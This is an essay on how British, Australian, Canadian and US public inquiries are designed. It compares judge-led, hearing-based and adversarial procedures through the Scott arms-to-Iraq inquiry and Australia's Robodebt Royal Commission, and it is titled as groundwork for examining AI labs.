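# Judge-led, hearing-based and adversarial inquiries into institutional failure, and how AI labs might be examined

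## What an inquiry into institutional failure is, and the choices in designing one

A public inquiry is a temporary, independent investigation that a government or legislature sets up to report publicly on a matter of public concern. British inquiries have examined train crashes, fires, mismanaged pension funds, deaths in custody and the decision to go to war. Inquiries usually examine public bodies, such as hospital trusts or police forces, but the law does not require that. A British minister can call an inquiry into any events that cause public concern, which could include an accident at an AI lab (a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models).

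According to the barrister Jason Beer, cited in the Institute for Government's explainer *Public inquiries*, an inquiry tries to find out what happened, why it happened and who is to blame, and what can stop it from happening again.

### Courts, regulators and internal reviews

Most British inquiries are held under the *Inquiries Act 2005*. Under section 2, a panel "is not to rule on, and has no power to determine" anyone's civil or criminal liability, so unlike a court it cannot convict, fine or award damages. The responsible department explains in the Act's explanatory notes that inquiries exist to restore public confidence by investigating the facts and recommending ways to prevent recurrence, and that their findings have no legal effect.

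Section 2 also lets a panel state facts from which a reader might infer liability. So the chair, who leads the inquiry and is responsible for its findings, can write that a manager ignored a warning, and prosecutors can then decide whether to act. Williams (2026) notes in *Public inquiries* that no prosecutions followed the 2011 report on Baha Mousa, an Iraqi who died in British army custody, although he reads it as containing findings of criminal conduct.

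In return, the public gets an inquiry into wider questions than a court can ask. Lady Justice Thirlwall began her inquiry after a jury had convicted the nurse Lucy Letby of harming babies at the Countess of Chester Hospital. Mondaq's *The Thirlwall Report* recounts that she asked how managers had responded to doctors' concerns, what the families had learned and when, and whether NHS oversight keeps babies safe. She reported in September 2026 that managers' concern for the hospital's reputation had contributed to a very long delay in calling the police, an issue that no jury would have had to decide on any criminal charge against Letby.

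A regulator has powers to punish and works continuously, but after a serious failure its own oversight may be part of what went wrong. *What we do and do not know about public inquiries* (Goodwin, Clarry and colleagues, 2025), a review of 57 studies, found that governments often turn to an inquiry where inspectorates, parliamentary scrutiny or the courts have already failed. It also cites Rajan and Topp's point that inquiries are good at making people explain themselves in public but weak at enforcing anything afterwards.

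An internal review can start at once, with full access to staff and records. But the institution that may be at fault picks the reviewer, writes the questions and decides what to publish. The main reason for an outside inquiry is to avoid this. It is harder to make an inquiry independent of government, because only ministers can call one under the 2005 Act. Williams finds no pattern in when they do. The government announced an inquiry into the Omagh bombing, for example, but refused a similar one into the Birmingham pub bombings of 1974.

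### Six separate choices

In an inquisitorial procedure, the official who will make the findings also decides what evidence to seek and how to question witnesses. In an adversarial (party-led) procedure, opposing parties gather, present and attack the evidence before a neutral decision-maker, as in an ordinary English trial. Researchers on UNSW's inquisitorial justice project class inquests, royal commissions and ombudsman proceedings as inquisitorial, and note that many institutions mix the two methods. British inquiries are designed to be inquisitorial. Section 17 of the 2005 Act leaves procedure to the chair, who must act fairly and avoid unnecessary cost. A government can also give the whole task to a specialist investigation board, a permanent technical body that investigates accidents to prevent recurrence and cannot punish or regulate.

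In British practice, witnesses are usually questioned mainly by counsel to the inquiry, a lawyer who acts on the chair's behalf and represents no party. Core participants, the people and bodies with a direct interest, receive evidence early and may propose or ask questions. Goodwin and colleagues describe how easily inquiries slip from inquisitorial to adversarial conduct, partly because they borrow so much from the courts, and partly because naming the people who contributed to a disaster amounts to blaming them, even if the chair promised at the start not to assign blame.

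An inquiry can question witnesses in public before a commission, panel or legislative committee (a hearing-based inquiry), or it can work mainly from records, with few or no public hearings (a document-based review). Section 18 of the *Inquiries Act 2005* requires the chair to take reasonable steps to let the public and reporters watch the proceedings and see the record. Under section 19, the chair or the minister can restrict that access, and the harms they may consider include damage to national security and disclosure of commercially sensitive information.

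Another choice is whether the inquiry can compel evidence. A statutory inquiry has legal power to compel witnesses and documents, and anyone who defies its notice without a reasonable excuse commits an offence. It cannot compel evidence that could be withheld in civil litigation, such as privileged legal advice. A non-statutory inquiry depends on voluntary cooperation, although a minister can later convert it into a statutory one, as happened with the inquiry into the Post Office's Horizon computer system. The UK Parliament's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill*, now in the House of Lords, may soon narrow this difference. It would place a duty of candour and assistance on public authorities and officials, including in non-statutory inquiries. According to Mondaq's *The Hillsborough Law Bill*, the duty could also reach private firms, such as a company that supplied a public authority with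 defective software that harmed members of the public.

The terms of reference are the written instructions that say what an inquiry must examine and what lies outside its scope. In a British inquiry, the minister writes them after consulting the chair, and can amend them later in the public interest. They can exclude a great deal. For example, when Congress had its two intelligence committees investigate the attacks of September 11, 2001, relevant questions about transport were left out, according to the House of Commons Public Administration Select Committee's *Government by Inquiry* (2005). A British minister can also end an inquiry early, though the Institute for Government knows of none who has.

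Finally, the minister must state whether the panel is to make recommendations. The Act treats recommendations about what should be done as separable from findings about what happened and why, though a panel may make recommendations without being asked. Most panels make many recommendations. The Institute counts 3,175 from 54 inquiries between 1990 and 2024, an average of nearly 60 each.

Statutory inquiries also have some safeguards for fairness. Before criticising someone, an inquiry must send that person a warning letter, so that they can respond before the report is published. Section 9 of the Act restricts the appointment of panel members who have a conflict of interest, meaning a financial or other stake that gives an investigator a reason to prefer one finding to another. The section does not cover the minister who appoints the panel.

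The familiar labels therefore describe different features of an inquiry. "Judge-led" refers to who is in charge, "hearing-based" to the main source of evidence, and "adversarial" to who controls how that evidence comes in and who tests it. A judge may work alone from documents, or preside over months of hearings at which every side's lawyers cross-examine witnesses. A panel without a judge may do either. By the Institute's count, judges or former judges have chaired 64% of British inquiries launched since 1990, but that figure alone does not show how those inquiries took evidence.

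### Why the purpose should come first

Emma Ireton (2025), in *Forensic, Policy, and Truth-Telling Inquiries and UK Public Inquiry Reform*, argues that ministers should settle what an inquiry is mainly for before they settle anything else. She sorts inquiries by primary purpose:

- A forensic inquiry looks back at particular events to expose wrongdoing and give a view on culpability. Her examples are the Bloody Sunday and Undercover Policing inquiries.
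- A policy inquiry examines broader failures of administration and regulation in order to shape future rules, as the Covid-19 Inquiry does.
- A truth-telling inquiry records the testimony of people who suffered harm and corrects the historical record. Ireland's inquiry into mother and baby homes is her example.

Each purpose calls for different evidence. If the dispute is over which officer knew what on a given night, the inquiry needs detailed, closely tested testimony and probably a judge or senior lawyer as chair. If the issue is whether a system of regulation works, statistics, commissioned papers and expert panels will be more useful, and Ireton would often prefer a subject expert as chair. A truth-telling inquiry needs someone with experience of working with survivors. She argues that without a declared purpose, participants press for all three at once, and the inquiry expands beyond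 its original scope ("mission creep"), takes longer and costs more.

Ireton applies the same reasoning to the argument over statutory powers. The Institute for Government finds that statutory inquiries have taken twice as long on average as non-statutory ones, while Ireton cites 2018 National Audit Office research that found non-statutory inquiries were not inherently quicker or cheaper. Both findings can be true, because ministers tend to give statutory powers to the large forensic inquiries, which would take years anyway. She adds that chairs often never use their powers of compulsion, since reluctant witnesses cooperate once they know the powers exist. The House of Lords committee that examined the system in 2024 also wanted flexibility. Its first recommendation, as set out in the UK Government's *Government Response to the House of Lords Statutory Inquiries Committee report*, was that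 ministers choose the legal basis and the chair case by case.

A weakness of Ireton's scheme is that the minister chooses the inquiry's purpose. She accepts that most inquiries contain elements of all three purposes, and participants often want different ones. For example, a department may want policy lessons while bereaved families want to know who was responsible. A minister who announces a policy inquiry into his own department is also announcing that individual culpability will get less attention. Williams would let Parliament order an inquiry on the advice of a permanent council, and would make finding the truth the primary purpose of every inquiry. This would take control away from the minister and so address his conflict of interest, but it gives the chair less help than Ireton's scheme does in deciding how much detail is enough.

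### From select committees to the 2005 Act

Parliament used to do this work itself, through committees of members. In *Government by Inquiry*, the House of Commons Public Administration Select Committee links the decline of this practice to the Marconi affair of 1912–13, when a parliamentary committee investigated claims that the government had corruptly favoured the Marconi company in a telegraph contract and that ministers had improperly benefited. That inquiry's members split strictly along party lines, and so did the House.

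The Tribunals of Inquiry (Evidence) Act 1921 grew out of a dispute over the destruction of contract papers at the Ministry of Munitions. One MP objected that findings would carry little weight unless witnesses gave evidence on oath, and the government responded with a general statute. Both Houses of Parliament had to pass a resolution before a tribunal could sit under the Act. Over the following decades, MPs complained that these tribunals ruined reputations without the protections of a trial, and in 1965 the prime minister, Harold Wilson, promised a royal commission. He named its members in February 1966, with Lord Justice Salmon as chair (Hansard, 1966).

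The Salmon Commission reported that November. It wanted to keep the 1921 Act, with amendments, and it set out six principles for the treatment of anyone whom a tribunal draws in:

1. Before a person becomes involved, the tribunal must be satisfied that there are circumstances that affect them and that it proposes to investigate.
2. Before they give evidence, they should know of any allegations against them and the substance of the evidence in support.
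3. They should have an adequate opportunity to prepare their case with legal advisers, normally at public expense.
4. Their own lawyer should have the chance to examine them, and they should be able to state their case in public.
5. The tribunal should hear any material witness they want called, if that is reasonably practicable.
6. Their own lawyer should have the chance to cross-examine on any evidence that may affect them.

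The fourth and sixth principles bring much of adversarial procedure into an inquisitorial body, which is why people have argued about them ever since. No government put them into law. Hansard (1978) shows that the chairman of a sitting tribunal was then using them as guidelines, while a peer complained of "disheartening indifference" to the commission's recommendations. Critics said the 1921 Act and its lawyers made inquiries slow and expensive. The House of Commons Public Administration Select Committee was not persuaded, because it found that no tribunal under the Act had lasted more than a year before the Crown Agents inquiry of 1978.

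The 2005 Act repealed the 1921 Act and replaced various other statutes. It gives the chair wide discretion over procedure and gives witnesses' lawyers no general right to cross-examine. It also removed the requirement for a vote in both Houses, so a minister now only has to inform Parliament. The same committee had objected to Parliament's shrinking role while the bill was going through.

Ministers have used the Act often. The Institute for Government counts 63 inquiries launched across the UK since 2005, compared with 41 in the 20 years before. Inquiries also take longer now, so more of them overlap. In January 2026, 27 were running or announced, the most ever at one time. There are now 22.

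### Other countries

Australia's federal inquiries, called royal commissions, operate under the Royal Commissions Act 1902. *Making Inquiries*, the Australian Law Reform Commission's review of that system, has separate headings for the method of inquiry, the Salmon principles, cross-examination and public access. Someone designing an inquiry would also have to consider each of these separately.

Lockwood's *A History of Royal Commissions* dates Canada's commissions to 1848, two years after the country's first Inquiries Act. They closely resemble British statutory inquiries. The legal text *Nature and Purpose of Commissions of Inquiry* describes bodies that can compel testimony and documents but can only report and recommend, must treat the people they criticise fairly, and cease to exist once they have reported.

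The United States has no single equivalent. The British MPs who visited Washington in 2004 found inspectors general inside agencies, presidential commissions, congressional committees, and one-off bodies such as the 9/11 Commission. Judges rarely take part. In *Mistretta v United States* (1989), the Supreme Court allowed judges to sit on a sentencing commission but warned the political branches against borrowing the judiciary's reputation for neutrality. The MPs overstated the ruling when they took it to mean that using judges in inquiries would generally be unconstitutional.

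### Five British inquiries compared

The inquiries below show that these choices can be combined freely. One judge examined the collapse of the bank BCCI in private, and another examined the sale of arms-related equipment to Iraq largely in public. Neither had the power to compel evidence. The inquiry into children's heart surgery at Bristol had legal powers and public hearings but no judge. The 1921 Act governed the inquiries into both Aberfan, where a colliery waste tip buried a village school, and Bloody Sunday, when soldiers shot civilians in Londonderry. The Aberfan tribunal finished within a year, while the Bloody Sunday Inquiry took twelve years and cost £272.5 million in 2024 prices.

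| Inquiry | Led by | Who called it | Power to compel | Where it heard evidence | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aberfan | Judge and two others | Minister, after a vote in both Houses | Yes | In public | 1966–67 |
| BCCI (Bingham) | Judge | Treasury and Bank of England | No | In private | 1991–92 |
| Arms to Iraq (Scott) | Judge | Minister | No | Mostly in public | 1992–96 |
| Bristol Royal Infirmary | Law professor and three others | Minister | Yes | In public | 1998–2001 |
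| Bloody Sunday (Saville) | Three judges | Minister, after a vote in both Houses | Yes | In public | 1998–2010 |

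## The case for a single judge who directs the investigation

In an English trial the judge hears what the parties choose to bring, so whatever neither side wants to raise usually stays out. That is a problem when an institution has failed, because opponents may both want to keep the same facts hidden. A hospital and the inspectors who passed it as safe may blame each other for a death, yet neither may want the inspection examined. A judge who directs the investigation does not depend on either of them to raise it. In *Inquisitorial justice in action*, the barrister Fiona Scolding counts this among the advantages of the inquisitorial method, because the tribunal decides for itself what is relevant and can commission evidence that no party has offered.

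An inquiry with a sole chair also produces a single account, whereas the parliamentary committee on the Marconi affair split along party lines. Scolding adds that recent chairs have treated the standard of proof as flexible, so a report can call one event possible and another likely. Readers can rely more on these judgements if one person made them all.

Lord Salmon, whose commission wrote the six principles of fairness, thought the chair must hold high judicial office, according to Jack Beatson's lecture *Should judges conduct public inquiries*. Judges spend their careers deciding which witness to believe, and a minister criticised in the report cannot dismiss its author. Ian Leigh's *Scott on trial* (1996) compares judges with parliamentary select committees, where a minister can often count on friendly backbenchers to accept weak answers and tone down the report.

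### How the procedure works

The Inquiry Rules 2006 fill in much of the procedure that section 17 of the *Inquiries Act 2005* leaves to the chair. A statutory inquiry in England usually runs like this:

1. **Written requests.** Under rule 9, the inquiry writes to each person whose evidence it wants, asking for a statement, documents or both. The statement answers the inquiry's questions, so the witness's lawyer does not choose what it covers.
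2. **Disclosure.** The inquiry's lawyers read what arrives, pick out what is relevant and give it to the core participants before the hearings.
3. **Proposed questions.** Core participants suggest questions for counsel to the inquiry to ask. The chair has the last word on whether counsel asks them.
4. **Oral evidence.** Under rule 10, only counsel to the inquiry and the panel may question a witness as of right. The chair can let the witness's own lawyer follow. A core participant's lawyer has to apply, naming the issues and saying whether the questions will raise anything new.
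5. **Warning letters.** Rule 13 requires one before any explicit or significant criticism, with a reasonable time to reply. Under rule 15 the letter must set out the criticism, the facts behind it and the supporting evidence. Rule 14 makes it confidential.
6. **Report.** The chair considers the replies, revises the draft and delivers the report to the minister.

Step 4 is the most restrictive, though perhaps less so in practice. Scolding says she has always been able to ask any relevant question, provided she put it courteously. Chairs may also let a party's lawyer ask something that counsel to the inquiry cannot ask without appearing to take sides. Scolding thinks witnesses talk more freely when they do not expect relentless cross-examination. But she accepts that interest groups can feel ignored, and that counsel's neutrality can look like a way of avoiding accountability.

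Most of the argument about delay is over warning letters. In a large inquiry many people receive one, most of them have lawyers, and the chair has to consider every reply. A House of Lords committee found that the rules prolonged inquiries by several months, the Morning Star reported, and the former Lord Chief Justice Lord Woolf wanted letters only where they would help to achieve justice. But Sir John Saunders, who chaired the inquiry into the Manchester Arena bombing, told a later committee, in evidence published by the UK Parliament, that the procedure may be cumbersome but that his team had found it "really useful".

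A Canadian case shows what can happen when an inquiry does not give a person notice of findings against him. *Judicial Inquiries and the Rule of Law* (Hoole, 2015) describes how Ivan Rand, a retired Supreme Court judge admired for his defence of civil liberties, investigated a fellow judge, Leo Landreville, between 1964 and 1966. Rand was examining whether Landreville had misused his earlier position as a mayor to help a gas company whose shares he had received below market value. Rand disregarded witnesses who spoke well of Landreville, kept interrupting his testimony and accused him of "gross contempt" for the law. He gave no notice of these findings, although the Canadian statute required it. Landreville resigned under threat of removal, and a court did not strike the findings down until 1977. It was never settled whether he had done anything that justified removal. A delay of several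 months to give notice is a small drawback by comparison, at least when the report is going to accuse a named person of misconduct. The delay is harder to justify for mild criticism of a large department.

### The Scott inquiry

Sir Richard Scott's inquiry into arms-related exports to Iraq predates these rules, and it tested the single-judge model about as hard as any inquiry has. Customs and Excise had prosecuted directors of Matrix Churchill, a machine-tool company, over exports to Iraq. The trial collapsed in November 1992 after a former minister, Alan Clark, changed his evidence under cross-examination. That month the prime minister commissioned Scott's inquiry, which reported three and a quarter years later, according to the government's statement in Hansard's *Scott Inquiry*. The two main issues were whether ministers had relaxed the guidelines on exports without telling Parliament,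 and whether they had acted properly in signing public interest immunity certificates, which ask a court to keep documents from the defence.

Scott relied mostly on documents and written answers. Leigh reports that Scott's team went through more than 200,000 pages and sent questionnaires, some of them 100 pages long, to more than 200 witnesses. He used the hearings to clear up what the answers left unclear. Over 60 witnesses gave more than 430 hours of evidence in public, and another 15 gave about 60 hours in private. None of them gave evidence under oath or compulsion.

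Scott and his counsel, Presiley Baxendale, asked the questions. Witnesses could take legal advice, but their lawyers had no right to examine them or cross-examine other witnesses. Ministers and officials ran up £750,000 in fees for this advice. Witnesses could correct their evidence afterwards and comment on draft passages that reflected badly on them.

Lord Howe, who had been foreign secretary for much of the period under investigation, opened his evidence in January 1994 by attacking this approach. *Howe says inquiry acting as detective, advocate and judge* (Connett, 1994) reported his complaint that Scott was ignoring the Salmon principles, since witnesses had no advance notice of allegations, no lawyer to speak for them and no chance to state their case. He said the judge and his team were acting as "detective, inquisitor, advocate and judge", words Lord Denning had used about himself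 after investigating the Profumo scandal alone in 1963. Howe (1996) expanded on these criticisms in the *Spectator* shortly before Scott's report came out.

Scott answered the same day that he did not regard Salmon's recommendations as a blueprint for every inquiry, and that following them would have delayed his report "by a number of years". His secretary called it "ludicrous" to give every witness and department a lawyer at the hearings. Departments had been consulted on the procedure, and no witness had complained to him. Scott later defended his approach in a lecture to the Chancery Bar Association, which Howe quotes. He said it was "unnecessary" for witnesses' lawyers to have an essential role in oral hearings, but agreed that an inquiry without statutory powers owes people the same fairness as one that has them.

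### Who was right

Scott has the stronger argument on whether witnesses had fair notice. His witnesses knew from the questionnaires what he would ask, and they could answer specific criticisms before publication. A letter to The Independent, *Precedents for the procedures of the Scott inquiry*, added that Denning's witnesses could not know what others had said about them because he sat in secret, whereas Scott's could read it in the newspapers. Howe's narrower complaint is harder to dismiss. He wrote that nobody had suggested to any witness that ministers and officials had acted together dishonestly, and a judge who might imply this should ask about it first.

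The argument about delay is more evenly balanced. Howe pointed to Aberfan, where the tribunal followed the Salmon principles in substance, heard 136 witnesses with only nine legal teams, and reported within nine months of the disaster. Croom-Johnson (1996), the judge who had chaired the Crown Agents tribunal, replied that complying with Salmon "did nothing to shorten our labours". He had heard 98 witnesses over 260 days, with lawyers for 28 parties, and taken four years. The Crown Agents inquiry is a better comparison for Scott's than Aberfan is, because it examined years of dealings by a public body rather than the collapse of a waste tip. But Scott's inquiry took more than three years without the lawyers, and nobody can check his estimate of how much longer it would have taken with them.

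Allowing each department one lawyer would have been a compromise. It would have answered much of the complaint about unfairness, and would have been very different from the arrangement that Scott's secretary ridiculed. Howe (1996) noted in a further letter, in *English Inquisition*, that Croom-Johnson had let five government bodies have counsel, partly to look after staff who had no lawyer of their own.

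Howe clearly has the better argument on questions of law. Scott had come to believe that successive governments had abused their power by relying for about 45 years on an emergency export-control statute of 1939. He circulated a discussion paper about it and collected written responses. When defendants in another Iraq export case, Ordtec, put the same point to the Court of Appeal, three judges heard argument for one day and rejected it unanimously. Howe concluded that Scott could have learned this early on by having counsel argue the point in front of him. That seems right, but it supports less than Howe wanted, because an inquiry can hold a day of legal argument without giving every witness a lawyer who may cross-examine.

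The law on immunity certificates is a less certain example. In the debate on the report (Hansard, 1996), Lord Lloyd of Berwick, then a serving Law Lord, said Scott had been wrong to find a "fundamental misconception" in the Attorney-General's advice. He thought most judges, though not all, would agree with him. He also wondered whether Scott's strong views about what the law ought to be had influenced his view of what it was in 1992. Lord Jenkins, a former home secretary, was unimpressed by judges writing to *The Times* to outvote the man the government had chosen to decide. He thought the more serious charge was that the Attorney-General had neither stopped the trial nor passed on a minister's reservations about signing, and that charge did not depend on the law of certificates.

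Scott did best where he could follow the documents. Howe maintained that ministers had never changed the export guidelines, because they and most of the officials said they did not think they had. He also cited a July 1990 meeting at which ministers had treated the old guidelines as still in force. Scott gave more weight to the papers written at the time of the decision, and concluded that they made it impossible to quarrel with the phrase "a more liberal policy". More lawyers would probably have brought him more testimony about what ministers believed, but he already had plenty of that. He had the papers because his own team had searched for them.

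Both men had a point about combining the roles. Leigh is right that an inquisitorial judge is supposed to be active. However, Scott sat alongside Baxendale and questioned witnesses with her, and a former minister, Richard Luce, left after three hours feeling that he had faced prosecuting advocates. Leigh himself concedes that the hearings drew heavy publicity long before the report appeared, so a witness could suffer more from a day's questioning than from the considered finding that followed.

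The 2006 Rules drew on both Salmon and Scott. The Salmon Commission had wanted witnesses to have a statutory right to legal representation, according to the Scottish Council of Law Reporting's *The role and conduct of public inquiries*. The Rules allow lawyers but require them to get the chair's permission for most questioning, which is close to Scott's position. They also require inquiries to notify people of criticism and include the evidence for it, which owes more to Salmon.

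### Judges, experts and panels

Scott's experience also bears on whether a judge should be in charge at all. Morokhovets (2016), in *The Role of Judicial Discourse in Distorting the Public Inquiry Image*, objects that judges bring the standards of the adversarial courts where they learned their trade. Morokhovets argues that these standards crowd out the search for truth and make inquiries look like inefficient trials. Hoole draws nearly the opposite lesson from Rand. He thinks people trust judges because of the procedures that restrain them in court, so a judge who abandons those procedures removes the reason for appointing one.

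The disagreement matters less than it seems, because the better approach depends on the inquiry's purpose. Hoole's argument is stronger when a report may end someone's career. But courtroom habits mostly hinder an inquiry into why a regulator missed a risk, and Hoole himself warns against using judges for inquiries that call for a different kind of truth-seeking.

Another objection is that a judge may lack technical knowledge. Scott had to examine how departments circulated intelligence, and the minister who opened the Lords debate noted that Scott had not felt qualified to recommend improvements to the system. When the government wanted a review of the intelligence used before the Iraq War, it chose a former Cabinet Secretary as chair and gave him a former Chief of the Defence Staff, a senior civil servant and two MPs, as Oxford University Press' *Chapter 17 Answers to quick test questions*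 recounts. A judge can sit with expert assessors, who advise but do not decide. Lord Justice Bingham did this in the BCCI inquiry and called their help invaluable. Scott refused, and a letter in The Spectator quotes him as calling assessors "impractical" and "otiose".

Assessors would also have helped with the reliance on one person's judgment. A sole chair produces a coherent account even when it is wrong, and no colleague can write a dissent to warn the reader. Rand and Scott were both distinguished judges, but each pressed a view of his own further than the law supported, with far worse results in Rand's case. Warning letters are only a partial check, because the people who reply have an obvious reason to object, and their replies go to the judge who drafted the criticism.

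Finally, judge-led inquiries can damage the reputation of the courts. Governments choose judges partly for their reputation for impartiality, and political findings cost them some of it. Critics called Lord Hutton's report on a controversy surrounding the Iraq War a "whitewash" in the government's favour. Scott faced the opposite criticism. *Howe rails against Scott* (Blackhurst, 1996) reported that Margaret Thatcher's former press secretary had accused Scott of risking "grievous bodily harm" to the judiciary, weeks before the report was public. The Independent's editorial *A matter of reputation and honour* said that public figures had rarely treated a senior judge with such contempt. Howe and his allies had an interest in discrediting the findings in advance, so their attacks are poor evidence that Scott was biased, but they do suggest that leading such an inquiry puts a judge's reputation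 at risk whatever the findings.

The House of Lords Statutory Inquiries Committee reviewed these questions in 2024 and found no single best template, although the public tends to ask for a judge. Its chair, Lord Norton of Louth, told the Lords in April 2025 that judges may be good at staying detached and weighing evidence but more used to adversarial proceedings, and that a specialist or a panel may sometimes be more suitable. UK Parliament's *Lords committee report on the effectiveness of statutory inquiries to be published*, which announced the findings, said that experts or panels could lead more inquiries.

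In the same debate Baroness Bottomley, a former health secretary, went further. She thought that the Letby case needed no judge-led inquiry because there was "very little new there". But the criminal trial was about Letby's own guilt, whereas Lady Justice Thirlwall's terms of reference cover the conduct of the hospital's managers. Bottomley had appointed Sir Cecil Clothier to investigate the nurse Beverley Allitt's murders of patients in the 1990s, and he had finished in nine months. Clothier, a lawyer who had also been health service ombudsman, is a good example of a chair with both legal and health service experience.

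The government responded on 10 February 2025 and accepted six of the committee's nine recommendations, according to the barristers' chambers 2 Hare Court (2025). One of the six was that ministers should choose the chair case by case. This commits them to very little, since the 2005 Act already let them appoint anyone suitable.

### The drift towards adversarial practice

Changing the chair may not change the procedure much either. In written evidence to the Scottish Parliament on the cost-effectiveness of inquiries, Emma Ireton said that many are inquisitorial in form but have taken on adversarial elements, particularly in how they gather and test evidence. She attributes this to the expectations of the public and participants, legal culture, and the habit of copying earlier inquiries without asking whether their procedure fits. Scotland's rules are very similar to England's.

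Her evidence also helps explain why the copying persists. No well-resourced body collects lessons about procedure, so each new team tends to start from whatever the last one did. Chairs sometimes act cautiously because they fear judicial review, in which a court could find their procedure unfair and delay the inquiry. Participants increasingly regard the long, forensic, statutory inquiry as the gold standard and suspect that anything lighter is a way to avoid scrutiny. Ireton notes that Australian royal commissions work under similar legislation but face less pressure to expand the role of participants, which suggests that the statute is not the main cause.

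It is difficult to say how far the drift has gone, because Ireton draws on research across the UK but does not offer a count, and others rely on impressions. Lord Faulks, who has been a witness, a lawyer and a chair at inquiries, told the Lords that they can resemble a particularly long civil trial. Lord Hendy, a barrister who usually represents the bereaved and injured, said that what matters is whether the parties control the issues and the evidence. He warned against treating cross-examination itself as a sign of the problem, since investigators of every kind use it. By that test, it would be drift if the chair began to settle the list of issues and witnesses by bargaining with core participants' lawyers, but not if counsel to the inquiry simply asked tough questions.

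New Zealand tried to avoid legalism by using more non-statutory inquiries, but these raised doubts because they could not compel evidence. In 2013 it created three tiers of statutory inquiry with the same powers but different scale and resources. Ireton would not copy this yet, because she expects participants to treat the lower tiers as second-rate. She would first have ministers hold some statutory inquiries lasting 12 to 24 months, to show that shorter ones can work. She would also let chairs decide when warning letters are necessary, relying otherwise on the general duty to act fairly. That would save time, but a chair like Rand could more easily decide that no letter was needed.

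## The case for taking evidence mainly at public hearings

Ireton wants shorter inquiries, and one obvious way to save time is to hold fewer public hearings. Each witness has to be prepared and scheduled, and several teams of lawyers may sit through the evidence. An inquiry could instead read the records and interview people in private. The case for hearings therefore depends on what people gain from watching witnesses answer in person.

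A department can spend weeks agreeing a written statement, but a witness on oath at a public hearing has to respond at once to each document they are shown, and anyone watching can notice when they avoid a question. Viewers can later compare the chair's findings with the evidence they saw. An official who wants to reject a finding has to explain away answers the public has already heard, which is harder than disputing a summary of a private interview.

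Hearings also let victims speak in the same place as the officials who harmed them. Rosanna Ellul of the charity INQUEST, which had consulted families from several major inquiries, told MPs on the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee that hearing from victims and bereaved people has cathartic value, as the record of its *Inquiry into the Recommendations of the Infected Blood Inquiry (Stage 1)* (2026) shows.

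Public testimony may also bring out new witnesses. A former employee who sees a manager deny something on a livestream can write in to contradict it. This is plausible but hard to prove. For example, the Australian inquiry described below received 1,099 submissions, but that total does not show how many people wrote because of a hearing they had watched.

### Commissions and legislatures

These benefits depend on who asks the questions. At a commission's hearing, counsel has read the documents, chooses the order of witnesses and can question one witness on a single subject for hours, while the person who will write the findings listens. At a legislative hearing, members usually take short turns, and each has their party's interests to consider.

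The MPs' session with Ellul shows how short questioning works even when nobody has anything to hide. Eight members put 55 questions to two witnesses. The chair, Simon Hoare, asked the other witness, Andrew Williams, which country runs inquiries best. Williams said they all had flaws, but Hoare pressed him, pretending to be a BBC reporter with a microphone, until Williams said he supposed Australia was "getting towards that" because it has different forms of inquiry for different purposes. Hoare then put the same question to Ellul. Williams had given a quotable expert opinion but no evidence of how well the Australian system works.

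### The Robodebt Royal Commission

One Australian inquiry is a good test, because much of the dispute was over what officials had known. From 2015 the Department of Human Services used tax records to look for people who had under-reported their earnings while on benefits. Entitlement depended on earnings in each fortnight, but the tax data covered longer periods, often a whole year. The department's system spread the income evenly across the period, a method called income averaging. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year and then lost their job would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including the months when they earned nothing. If they could not prove otherwise, the department demanded money back. The New Daily (2022) reported that the department recovered more than A$750 million from nearly 400,000 people.

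The government conceded in a court case in late 2019 that this was unlawful, and the scheme ended. A new government set up a royal commission in August 2022 under Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland. She had to find out how the scheme had got through Cabinet and then continued for four years.

Holmes started with documents. The Royal Commissions Act 1902 (current text, Office of Parliamentary Counsel, 2026) lets a commission summon witnesses, demand documents and use search warrants. She issued 180 notices to produce documents and 200 to give information, and the government handed over more than 958,000 documents, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's own count. Legal privilege and Cabinet confidentiality would normally have kept many of the important ones from the public. *The New Daily's ‘Rushed and disastrous’ (2023)* called these "two iron curtains"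 and described how the inquiry overcame them.

Preparation was far from complete when the hearings began. Greggery (2023), who was senior counsel assisting, recalls in *Justice for Robodebt* that documents were arriving so late that he wanted to postpone the first hearing. Holmes refused, telling him, "We aren't supposed to know everything. Ask questions and press for answers."

By then the main sequence of events was fairly clear from the papers. In November 2014 the Department of Social Services, which handled policy, obtained legal advice that the proposed averaging "did not accord with legislation", according to the legal magazine LSJ. On 12 February 2015 the Department of Human Services told the minister, Scott Morrison, in writing that the law would have to change. He signed the document on 20 February. But by 26 February officials had written in a draft Cabinet proposal that no change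 in the law was necessary. A Cabinet committee approved the proposal in March.

The papers contained no reason for this reversal. Greggery says that no employee of either department gave a clear explanation at the hearings. A review of documents alone could not have established this. A gap in the files may only mean that somebody lost a memo, but if the people involved answer on oath and none of them can give a reason, it is much more likely that there was no good reason.

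Counsel also got answers about later events. Kathryn Campbell, who had run the Department of Human Services, had told its staff in an email that it had not changed how it assessed people's income. By Greggery's account, she told the commission that this claim had been known to be untrue. The department's chief lawyer, Annette Musolino, had received advice in 2017 that averaging was unlawful. She testified that she had delegated reviewing the advice, but nobody produced a record of this and Holmes rejected her evidence. The commission also heard from two mothers whose sons had taken their own lives after the scheme raised debts against them. Both mothers had tried without success to get honest answers from the department.

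Holmes reported in July 2023, less than eleven months after her appointment. Albanese, in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, quotes her description of the scheme as "neither fair nor legal". She found that officials had left averaging and its legal problems out of the Cabinet proposal, and had misled the Ombudsman when he investigated in 2017. Neilson (2023), in *‘Compromised’ in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report*, describes her criticism of the departments' legal teams, which had a habit of leaving unwelcome advice in draft so that it never became final.

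The government accepted 56 of the 57 recommendations, at least in principle, and rejected the one that would have ended automatic confidentiality for Cabinet documents. But accepting most of the report carried little political risk for ministers, since their opponents had designed the scheme. They could also waive privilege over the Solicitor-General's advice without exposing a decision of their own. A government examining its own policy might have been much less helpful.

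### What the Senate missed

The Senate, the upper house of the Australian parliament, had already ordered an inquiry into the same scheme in February 2017. Campbell and her deputy, Malisa Golightly, appeared at a hearing of its committee on 8 March. The department had claimed in its written submission that the expanded scheme did not change how it calculated income, and Golightly repeated this at the hearing, sitting beside Campbell. The scheme continued for more than two and a half years after that.

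The senators struggled to challenge Golightly because the departments were still withholding the papers that would have contradicted her. More time would not have helped much without the 2014 legal advice, the February 2015 document and somebody able to take her through them line by line. Legislators who question a company's executives face the same problem, because the executives know what is in the company's files and the legislators usually do not.

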